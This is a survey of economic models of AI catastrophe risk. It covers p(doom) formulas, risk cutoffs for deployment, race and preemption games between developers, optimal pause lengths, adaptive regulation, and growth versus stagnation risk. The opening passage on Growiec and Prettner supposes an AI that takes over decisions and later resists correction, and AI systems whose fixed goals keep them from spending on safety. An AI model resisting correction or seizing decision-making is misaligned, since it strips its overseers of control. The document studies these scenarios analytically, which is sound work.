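Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They begin with four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over important decisions (p₂), that its goals are then misaligned with human flourishing (p₃), and that an initially aligned system later goes wrong and resists correction (p₄). The probability of doom is

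p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄,

which comes to about 19% if every probability is one half. They argue that explosive growth requires AI systems to take over decisions, because human managers and officials would be too slow. The great benefit and the great danger therefore come together. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and with an aligned AI in charge it might grow by 30%.

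Their planner, who discounts the future by 3% a year and has a γ of 1.5, accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (One passage misplaces the decimal point, giving 0.0028%.) If extinction were certain but delayed, she would accept the AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left. The highest immediate risk she would accept rises to 45% with log utility and falls to about one in 100,000 with a γ of 2.

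The tolerated risk of 0.28% is far below what Jones's models allow, mainly because Growiec and Prettner give life a much higher value. Their utility function reaches zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, the minimum is one dollar a year. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's growth model. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption and nothing else changed, the tolerated risk would rise to about 16%.

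They then ask how much of its consumption humanity should give up every year, forever, to make an AI takeover safe. They use log utility, which they consider the conservative choice. To avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption. To avoid a 1% risk of immediate extinction followed by a 1% risk 50 years later, the planner would give up between 12% and 98%, depending on growth and the discount rate. They conclude that even such low risks justify giving up at least 10%.

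In the model, these sacrifices would be less painful than they sound. If consumption grows by 30% a year, people who give up 87.5% of it are always about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, avoiding the two 1% risks is worth a quarter of consumption, or a delay of about one year. It isn't surprising that a planner would wait a year for unlimited growth to remove a 2% chance of extinction.

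Like Jones's $100,000, these figures measure how much safety is worth, so they don't show that spending 10% of consumption would make AI safe. Growiec and Prettner compare the figures with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic AI risks. The difference is so large that some additional spending would probably be worthwhile even if most of it achieved little.

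### Safety measures that change the pace of development

Lashkari asks whether anyone can choose safety spending separately from the intensity of AI use, as Jones's two models assume. He observes that most of the safety proposals in a 2024 article by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect AI development, and some specific measures support his point.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building secure processors into AI chips so that countries can check that others follow agreed rules for training and using AI, or even enforce those rules. They hope the security features would add only a small percentage to the cost of a chip. But the rules might forbid any training run above a certain size until regulators know it is safe. In that case the main drawback would be slower development,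 which doesn't appear in a safety budget.

Testing a system before release takes time as well as money. If a developer spends an extra year on tests, the revenue it loses by waiting may be far more than what it pays its testers.

Alignment research can also speed up AI development. Growiec and Prettner describe the industry's main plan as using each generation of AI systems to help train and supervise the next. Under this plan, safety researchers need increasingly capable AI to do their work. Methods that make a system follow instructions more reliably also make it a better product, which gives companies more reason to build it.

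Jones's division fits some measures better, such as stockpiling vaccines or building shelters, which a government can do without much effect on how fast anyone develops AI. But for the measures above, a planner has to choose safety and AI use together.

In the earlier example of partial use, the benefit was 30a and the probability of catastrophe 0.2a², and the planner chose 59% of full use, with a risk of 7%. Suppose a safety program costs 2 units of utility and halves the risk at every level of use. If she kept use at 59%, the risk would fall to 3.5% and expected utility would rise from 109.5 to 111.7. Moving to full use would raise expected utility further, to 115.2, but the risk of catastrophe would be 10%, higher than the 7% without the program. If her utilities are correct, she is right to accept this risk, though the program would seem to have failed if judged by the final risk alone.

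### Private and social cutoffs

The planner counts everyone's gains and losses, while a company or government that builds AI may count only its own. With no background risk, the cutoff is the gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe. A developer who would gain 10 and lose 40 therefore accepts a risk of up to 10/50, or 20%. If society as a whole would gain 1,000 and lose 99,000, its cutoff is 1,000/100,000, or 1%. At a risk of 10%, the expected gain to the developer is 5, and the expected loss to society is 9,000.

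The developer receives 1% of society's gain but bears only 0.04% of its loss. If it also bore 1% of the loss, which is 990, its cutoff would match society's at 1%. A penalty of 950 for causing a catastrophe would raise its loss to that level, if someone could collect it.

The same private developer would be too cautious if society stood to gain 1,000 and lose only 1,000, because society's cutoff would then be 50%. This could happen if AI cured many diseases but its developer could charge for only a small part of the benefit. Whether competition makes AI too dangerous therefore depends on the developer's share of the gain compared with its share of the loss, not just on how much of the gain goes to other people.

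The value of spending on safety also depends on whose lives are counted. At $10 million per life, the reduction in risk in Jones's baseline, a third of a percentage point, is worth about $33,000 to each person. That adds up to around $170 million for a company whose 5,000 employees cared only about their own lives, and about $11 trillion for the whole American population. Jones thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research. Such a tax would also slow development, so it is another measure that changes both of the choices in his model.

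Developers may also differ from the planner in their attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide whether to deploy transformative AI. They think these people's careers and public statements suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk, and that competition might push them to gamble anyway.

### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. In a simple version, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

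A team gets a utility of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a catastrophe. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If there are n teams and one of them lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount. Winning in place of an equally safe rival is worth e · s to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe. These effects balance when

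s = 1/(n · e),

or at full safety if this number is above 1. With two teams and an e of 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%. If the two teams disliked each other only half as much, with an e of 0.5, they would both choose full safety.

The race can become more dangerous when each team knows its own capability. With two teams and an e of 1, each team then chooses a safety level of half its capability, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 50% to 67%. A weak team knows that it can win only by taking fewer precautions, which forces a strong team to take fewer as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to build superintelligence.

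*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that teams cut safety when they are losing. In the experiment, people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. It tested whether unsafe choices came from the level of risk, people's attitudes to risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove people to take risks. Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, so the experiment can't show how people behave when an unsafe choice endangers everyone.

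### Fear of a careless rival

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies the final decision in a race between two developers. Suppose deploying an AI costs 8 and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first to deploy wins a prize V and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose 400. Each developer's expected loss from catastrophe is therefore 20% of 400, or 80.

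| Choice | Expected payoff to the developer |
|---|---|
| Deploy first | 0.8V − 80 − 8 |
| Let the rival deploy | −80 |

The expected loss of 80 appears in both rows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above 10. A developer without a rival would deploy only if V were above 110, and a planner who counted both developers' losses would deploy only if it were above 210. When V is between 10 and 110, both developers race to deploy an AI even though the winner expects to be worse off than if nobody had built it. Tan calls this the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe ten times worse widens the region, because the lower bound stays at 10 while the upper bound rises to 1,010.

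This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy even if the developer doesn't, which makes the rival's AI a background risk in the two-state formula. If the rival would hold back too, waiting would be worth zero instead of −80, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers can agree not to race before the race has begun, and cooperation is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. The main difference between the two models is whether rivals can still influence each other.

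Fear of catastrophe can even lead a cautious developer to deploy sooner. Suppose she believes that her AI has an 80% chance of being safe but her rival's has only a 70% chance. Her expected loss is then 120 if she lets the rival deploy and 88, excluding any prize, if she deploys first, so she should deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing to her. The worse she thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger this reason becomes. Tan finds similar reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

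If she is right about the rival and can't stop it, deploying first makes the world safer. But both developers may believe they are the careful one and deploy earlier to get ahead of each other. In Tan's model, the chance that an AI is safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is how fast researchers learn. If λ is 0.4 for the careful developer and 0.3 for the careless one, their AIs have an 80% and a 70% chance of being safe after four years. If their rivalry leads the careful developer to deploy after two years, her AI has only a 55% chance of being safe, and everyone would have been better off waiting four years for the careless developer's AI.

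Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. A regulator could require developers to deposit money before deployment, and keep the deposit of any developer that deployed without a safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Or a treaty could give the loser a share of the prize. In the example, the first developer would behave as the planner wants if it would lose 800 by deploying unsafely, twice the private cost of a catastrophe, or if the rival received about 48% of the prize. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of human extinction, but argues that smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

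### When losing counts as a catastrophe

How much risk a developer accepts also depends on how bad it would be for a rival to win. In the earlier example, successful AI is worth 130 and catastrophe zero. If a developer expects a rival to build AI whenever she doesn't, her alternative to going ahead is the rival's AI instead of the status quo.

| Utility if a rival succeeds | Cutoff if the rival's AI is safe | Cutoff if the rival's AI has a 20% risk of catastrophe |
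|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 38% |
| 50 | 62% | 69% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, she gives a rival's success the same utility as catastrophe, so she will accept any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials may tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable to them. The table shows that they could do so without considering defeat as bad as extinction. But to have a cutoff near 100%, they would have to consider living under a rival's power almost as bad as everyone dying. Few people would probably accept that comparison if it were stated openly.

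The same assumption can have the opposite effect when rivals are deciding whether to keep an agreement. In a model by Aarne and Petrie, two powers have agreed to limit AI development, and keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one breaks it, a race follows that has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing is worth zero, the same as catastrophe. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 1.35 (0.9 × 1.5) times the chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so a power should keep the agreement unless it thinks that chance is above 74%.

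Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that countries would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of zero, a power would break the agreement when its chance of winning was above 61%. Fear of losing makes developers less careful once they are racing, but it also gives them a reason not to start a race.

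## What a single, once-for-all choice leaves out

The planner in these models decides once. Near the end of his slides, Lashkari writes a version of the problem in which she decides again in every period:

V(z, s) = max over x and T of [1 − π(x, z, s)] · (u(z − T − x) + β · E[V(z′, s′) | T, x])

V is the expected utility of everything from this period on if she chooses well both now and later. Society has resources z, spends T of them on developing AI and x on safety, and consumes the rest. (T is an amount of resources here, not a number of years.) The other variable, s, presumably describes what people know about the danger. The next period's values, z′ and s′, depend partly on this period's choices, so investing in AI can leave society richer, better informed, or both. As in Jones's safety model, β discounts the future.

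A catastrophe multiplies the whole expression by zero. It removes every later choice as well as this period's consumption, so humanity's loss depends on what it would have chosen later. In the earlier example, the status quo was worth 100, successful AI 130 and catastrophe zero. Suppose that waiting carries no penalty.

| If nobody builds the AI now, people will | Value of not building now | Cutoff for building now |
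|---|---|---|
| never build it | 100 | 23% |
| build it later at a 20% risk | 104 | 20% |
| build it later at a 5% risk | 123.5 | 5% |
| build it later at a 40% risk | 78 | 40% |

The static cutoff of 23% applies only if the alternative is never to build. If the planner might be able to build a much safer AI later, she should accept less risk today. She also has more reason to prevent other disasters in the meantime, since a pandemic that ended humanity would destroy a future worth 123.5 instead of 100. If she expects her successors to be reckless, she should accept more risk today. The two-state formula still works at each date, but the value of not building now has to account for the best, or the most likely, later choices.

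### How long to wait

Waiting is rarely free, because other dangers continue in the meantime. Let p(t) be the probability of catastrophe if people build the AI at time t, and let m be the yearly hazard of something else ending the story first. If the only aim is to reach the world with successful AI, the planner should maximize the chance of getting there:

W(t) = e^(−mt) · (1 − p(t)).

Waiting lowers the first factor and, if safety research makes progress, raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

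−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = m.

The left side is the percentage by which a year's safety work raises the chance of a successful launch. The planner should wait while this percentage is above m and build when it falls to m. Bostrom credits this rule to Binder (2021).

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by about a tenth a year, so that p = 0.2e^(−0.1t), and m is 1% a year. In the first year, the risk falls by about 2 percentage points, which raises the 80% chance of a successful launch by about 2.5% in relative terms. That is more than 1%, so waiting improves the overall chance of success. The two rates become equal after 7.9 years, when the risk has fallen to 0.01/0.11, or 9.1%. The chance of surviving that long is 92.4% and the chance of a successful launch is then 90.9%, so the overall chance of success rises from 80% to about 84%. After 30 years, the risk from launching would be only about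 1%, but the overall chance of success would have dropped to 73%.

Under the static comparison, building at once is justified with these numbers because a 20% risk is below the 23% cutoff. Building at once is better than never building, but worse than building in eight years.

How long the planner should wait depends heavily on m, the background hazard. If it is 0.1% a year, she should wait 30 years and launch at a risk of 1%, which gives her a 96% chance of success. If it is 2.5% a year, she shouldn't wait at all. The risk of extinction from other causes is probably closer to 0.1% a year, while 2.5% is roughly the yearly death rate of people who have 40 years left to live. A planner who counts only the people now alive therefore has much less reason to wait than one who wants humanity to survive.

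### Bostrom's launch dates

Bostrom takes the view of people now alive, so the years they live before the launch count too. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk from the AI falls at a constant rate k, maximizing their life expectancy means launching once the risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

The table applies this rule to an initial risk of 50%, with the 40 and 1,400 years of his go/no-go model.

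| Yearly rate of safety progress, k | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 3% | 4.1 years | 44% |
| 5% | 8.7 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.7 years | 11% |
| 50% | 4.8 years | 5% |
| 100% | 3.0 years | 2% |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. When progress is very slow, a year's delay loses more lives than it saves, so it is better to launch while most people can still benefit. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes so low that waiting longer gains little. The best launch date is latest when progress is between these extremes. If the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

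A planner who repeats the calculation every year doesn't keep postponing the launch, even though the people alive next year will also have about 40 years left on average. The rule is to launch when the risk falls to a set level rather than on a set date, so the remaining wait shrinks as the risk falls.

Across his simpler models, Bostrom usually finds delays of less than ten years. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the delays, because the distant centuries that a successful launch would bring count for less. If life would be much better after the launch, discounting can instead shorten them, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner. But even a much better life justifies only a limited risk. In the row for 10% progress, the launch threshold is 19.4% if the quality of life stays the same. It can never exceed 20% however good life becomes, because once the future is valuable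 enough, the planner cares almost entirely about her chance of reaching it.

Safety progress may also speed up once there is a finished system to study. Bostrom expects moderate progress before anyone can build AGI, then weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and diminishing returns after that. In this model, a short pause just after AGI becomes possible is worth far more than the same delay earlier, so the best policy is often to hurry towards AGI and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The result depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, and nobody has evidence for that yet because nobody has studied an AGI.

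The wait could be much longer if medicine slowed ageing first. Bostrom notes that if age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, postponing the launch for 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

In Bostrom's last timing model, tests help the planner learn how dangerous the system is. The initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and a system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. The average risk is 50% before any test. One passed test lowers it to about 20%, and one failed test raises it to about 80%, even if the system hasn't changed. The best plan is therefore a policy of launching soon if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their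 decision.

### When a pause goes wrong

All of these waiting times assume that someone can stop the launch and use the time well. Bostrom lists many ways an attempted pause could make things worse. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, drive the work underground or into military programs, or need a control apparatus that outlasts it. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, making progress explosive once the pause ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

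Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, but in the example with a 7.9-year wait, a fairly small risk of failure is enough to cancel the benefit. The wait raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points. If a botched pause would leave that chance at only 50%, a pause isn't worth attempting when the risk of botching it is above about 12%. This is a reason to avoid careless pauses, and equally a reason to work on making a good one possible. In the version he posted online, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and notes that a complete answer would have to include other factors.

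### Pausing in Jones's growth model

Houlden adds a pause to Jones's growth model. Consumption grows by 2% a year during the pause and by 30% a year while people run the AI. The AI's hazard starts at 1% a year, and a six-month pause lowers it to either 0.95% or 0.9%.

The pause delays the fast growth, and the delay is a loss because the planner discounts the future. In most of the cases he tries, this loss outweighs the added safety. The pause is worthwhile only when the utility function has low curvature and either the planner discounts the future little or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. A planner with low curvature runs the AI for much longer, so she benefits more from a lower hazard. The pause raises the value of the future by at most 3.27% and lowers it by up to about 0.4%, which are larger effects than one might expect from six months.

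He then lets the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% a year during the pause. At 10%, five years of pausing lower the hazard from 1% to 0.6%, and 13 years lower it to 0.27%. He originally concluded that the planner would pause at all only if safety progress is fast and either curvature or the discount rate is low.

In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind those results. The program had returned a local optimum instead of the global one, and the corrected code finds that pausing is best in more cases. This can happen when a short pause is worse than no pause but a long one is better, because a program that tries only small steps away from "no pause" would never find the long one. His original table therefore understates how often pausing is best, but the error doesn't affect its broader finding that curvature and discounting matter a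 great deal.

### Learning the hazard before committing

A pause can also help without making the AI any safer, if people use the time to find out how dangerous the AI is. For example, Jones's planner, with log utility and 10% growth, might face a hazard of either 1% or 2% a year with equal probability. She would use the AI for 40 years if she knew the hazard was 1%, but wouldn't use it at all if she knew it was 2%.

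Committing in advance to T years gives her an expected utility of

(6 + 0.1T) · ½(e^(−0.01T) + e^(−0.02T)).

| Plan | Years of use if the hazard is 1% | Years of use if it is 2% | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the AI | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Commit at once | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.04 |
| Learn the hazard first | 40 | 0 | 6.35 |

If the planner must commit at once, she chooses a compromise that suits neither case and is barely better than doing nothing. Learning the hazard first is worth about nine times as much as the AI is worth without that knowledge. Given her utility function, she would give up nearly a third of her consumption forever to learn the hazard before choosing. If she discounts the future at 2% a year and consumption stays constant while she waits, she would rather wait a century for the answer than commit today.

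This result holds only if she has a source of information other than the AI's record so far, such as tests, near misses or a better theory, which can reveal the danger without killing her. If the only evidence she gets after she starts using the AI is that she is still alive, then after 7.5 safe years the probability that the hazard is 2% has fallen only from 50% to 48%. She could have predicted this change before she started, because survival is the only observation she can act on. Being free to reconsider therefore gives her no advantage, and she stops after the same 7.5 years as a planner who committed in advance.

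### Gradual adoption when harm is irreversible

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that learns about a new technology while adopting it. Each of the economy's many sectors can use either an old technology or the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have a disastrous use, which would cause more damage in some sectors than in others. If the disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even if they clearly harmed students' learning.

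As time passes without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that none is coming. If she starts with a 20% probability that the technology is disastrous, and a disastrous technology would reveal itself at a rate of 10% a year, the probability falls to about 8% after ten years without a disaster and 3% after 20. She therefore adopts the technology first in the sectors where the possible damage is smallest, and later in more dangerous ones. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption starts slowly and accelerates only once she is nearly sure that the technology is safe.

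When the new technology improves faster, the planner may do best to adopt it more slowly. This reverses Jones's result that the planner runs the AI for longer when it brings more growth. In one numerical example, the new technology now produces 20% more than the old one, whose output grows by 2% a year. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that disaster strikes a sector and traps it, and the planner discounts the future at 5%. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, she adopts it in any sector where the damage from a disaster would be no more than 11% above the technology's own output. If it improves by 4% a year, that limit is under 6%.

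The damage a technology can do grows with its abilities. At a 5% discount rate, the present value of a trapped sector's net loss is 50 times the first year's loss if the loss grows at 3% a year, and 100 times if it grows at 4%. A short delay also matters less when most of the technology's value lies far in the future. Both effects favor adopting a faster-improving technology more slowly. Early on, faster improvement may still justify faster adoption, because the new technology soon becomes much more productive than the old one, but Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the case for caution eventually outweighs this productivity gain.

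Their planner is risk-neutral but still cautious, because they assume that mistakes are hard to undo and grow worse with capability. The disasters they have in mind, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, reduce output but leave people alive. They also assume that the danger becomes clear with time, no matter how few sectors use the technology, so waiting is a good way to learn about it. They warn that their conclusions depend on the modeling assumptions.

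### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

If people learn about a technology only by using it, waiting is less attractive. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and there are two periods. At full scale, it yields 3 per period if it is good and −2 if it is bad. At half scale, it yields half as much. Nobody can scale it back down. Full use from the start has an expected value of 1.

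If people will learn after one period whether the technology is good or bad, whatever they do, they should wait and adopt it only if it is good, which is worth 1.5. If they can learn this only by using the technology at half scale or more, they should start at half scale, the smallest step that would reveal the danger. This is worth 1.25, because they can expand a good technology but remain stuck with half of a bad one.

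Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how fast to scale up a technology that nobody can scale down. The company knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, and it may feel less of the harm than society does or capture more of the gain. They find that no policy gives the regulator a better worst case than an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

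The cap limits any company that wants to go faster. If a company chooses to go slower, it does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news comes, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society gains from this restraint too. The regulator therefore doesn't have to know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with the same guarantee, only this one is time-consistent, meaning the regulator never has a reason to abandon it halfway.

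The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. Rules that may change can also discourage innovation. Gans (2024), who studies how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. An adaptive limit would have to change in response to evidence about the technology without leaving developers to guess what the rule will be.

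### The danger of standing still

Waiting is dangerous if the world is already in a vulnerable condition, and development can be dangerous in itself. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the distinction between these risks from a 2014 book by Bostrom. State risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as having no defense against asteroids, and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. Transition risk, or step risk, comes from a change, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't build up over time.

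Jones's static models include the risk of using AI, but his planner can always decline to use it and live safely. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to the common assumption in this literature that stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, a world that stops developing keeps its present level of risk forever and will eventually suffer a catastrophe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

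Growth can lower risk in two ways. It can bring protective technology sooner, so that people spend less time at each dangerous level. It also makes people richer, which may make them willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk would then rise as a society becomes able to build dangerous technologies and fall once it is rich enough to protect itself. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In an earlier paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is now near its peak.

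The argument from wealth is strong if the curvature parameter γ is 2 but much weaker at the lower values that Lashkari infers from the evidence. Separately, Growiec and Prettner warn that AI systems that run the economy may never spend enough on preventing existential risk, however rich the economy gets, if their goals are fixed before anyone realizes that consumption adds to that risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that doing the same dangerous experiments earlier doesn't change their total risk. But if people take less care when they hurry, and risk therefore rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, faster growth adds transition risk, which complicates the case for speed.

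In an example that adds up the two kinds of risk, a stretch of progress would take 100 years at today's pace. The state hazard is 0.1% a year throughout. The transition hazard is 0.025% a year at today's pace and rises with the square of speed.

| Speed, relative to today | State hazard, total | Transition hazard, total | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 19.1% |
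| 1 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 11.8% |

Doubling the pace is safest here, while quadrupling it is no safer than keeping the current one. Any state hazard makes some progress better than none over a long enough future. But the best speed depends on the ratio of the two hazards, which nobody has measured.

The case for acceleration also concerns progress in general. The 2024 version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, considers a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which everything speeds up together. It allows for exceptions when policy fails badly or when acceleration contributes to risk directly, and a race to build one dangerous technology could meet both conditions. Speeding up vaccines would be a very different policy from speeding up superintelligence, and an argument about the average of all technologies gives no basis for choosing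 between them.

### Pacing AI development

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts both kinds of risk into one monthly hazard for a company developing advanced AI:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · F′] · e^(−S).

F is the capability of the company's best system, and F′ is how fast that capability is improving. The state hazard h(F) applies every month that a system of that capability is in use, and the step hazard k(F) applies to each unit of progress. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts the hazard of every later system to 36% of what it would have been.

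Slowing down lets the company reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also keeps the company at each level for more months, so it can either lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. If there were no step hazard, and the state hazard were the same at every capability, going slower would only add months of exposure. Delay helps in the baseline because most of the danger comes late, from the most capable systems, and knowledge gained earlier reduces it. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75% over 18 months. Slowing down just enough to finish one month later would lower it by about 2 percentage points.

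Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will be more than 12 months late. The ceiling is close to 1%, an example proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The deadline represents how much of its lead over its nearest rival a country could accept losing.

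Without any safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. The company would have to halve the hazard nearly six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if all of its computing power goes to safety. That would take 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows. So if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

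He proposes that the company learn before it develops, starting by putting all its computing power into safety. Its supply of computing power grows fourfold every year, so after a year's delay it can repeat the original course of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Much of the rest can go to further safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and everything they would have received in the first two years.

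The large improvement, from 75% to 8%, follows from numbers that Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, because nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. He also assumes that the danger ends when development is complete. The calculation is more useful for showing that a regulator would need to know how productive safety research is, because that determines whether a ceiling and a deadline can both be met, and the regulator has to commit to both before finding out.

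### Caution without curvature

A catastrophe that ends all later choices can also change a planner's apparent attitude to risk. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent that values every unit of gain or loss equally. The agent repeatedly chooses between a safe step and a gamble, and if its stock falls to zero, it can make no more choices.

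In one case, the safe step adds 1 to the stock. The gamble adds 24 with a probability of 65% and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. An agent looking one step ahead would always gamble. An agent that looks further ahead plays safe whenever its stock is 30 or less, because a loss would end the game and prevent any later gambles. Even when its stock is far above zero, a loss of 30 lowers the value of its future by about 2.2 times as much as a gain of 24 raises it. This resembles the loss aversion that psychologists observe in people, but it comes entirely from the structure of the game.

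When the stock is shrinking, the pattern reverses. If the safe option loses 16 every time, and the gamble loses 18 on average but might win 30, the agent gambles when it is close to ruin, because playing safe would only delay ruin. Chen finds both patterns across the 495 sets of numbers he tries.

The two cases correspond to the two pictures of AI that Bostrom contrasts, Russian roulette and surgery. A healthy and growing civilization should protect the good opportunities ahead of it, while one that is heading for ruin anyway should accept a gamble that looks bad on its own. Chen's stock of points differs greatly from human extinction, and he doesn't claim to explain human behavior. The result also bears on the dispute about curvature, because a cautious choice about AI doesn't show that a planner has a high γ. She may expect better choices later.

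### When deciding once is enough

The static answer is exact when waiting would improve neither safety nor knowledge. If the risk p(t) never falls, the chance of reaching a successful future, e^(−mt)(1 − p), only shrinks with time, so the planner should build either now or never. Jones's once-for-all choice fits this case because people have already waited and more waiting can't lower the risk. The hazard in his growth model is then the danger that remains after safety research, so a survey about today's systems would be the wrong source for it.

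A planner should also build at once if waiting would reduce the risk from building too slowly to make up for the background hazard. In the example where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, that happens when the background hazard is 2.5% a year or more.

New information has value to a planner only if it could change what she does. If Jones's planner with log utility thought the hazard was either 2% or 3% a year, she would refuse the AI in both cases, so she would gain nothing by finding out which was true. In the yes-or-no example with a 23% cutoff, learning whether the risk is 5% or 15% would also be useless, unless the answer affected how long to wait.

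Finally, the danger may lie entirely in switching the system on, with no test beforehand that could reveal it. In that case, the planner learns nothing before switching it on and has no risk left to manage afterwards. If safety research has also stalled, Lashkari's dynamic problem reduces to Jones's yes-or-no choice.
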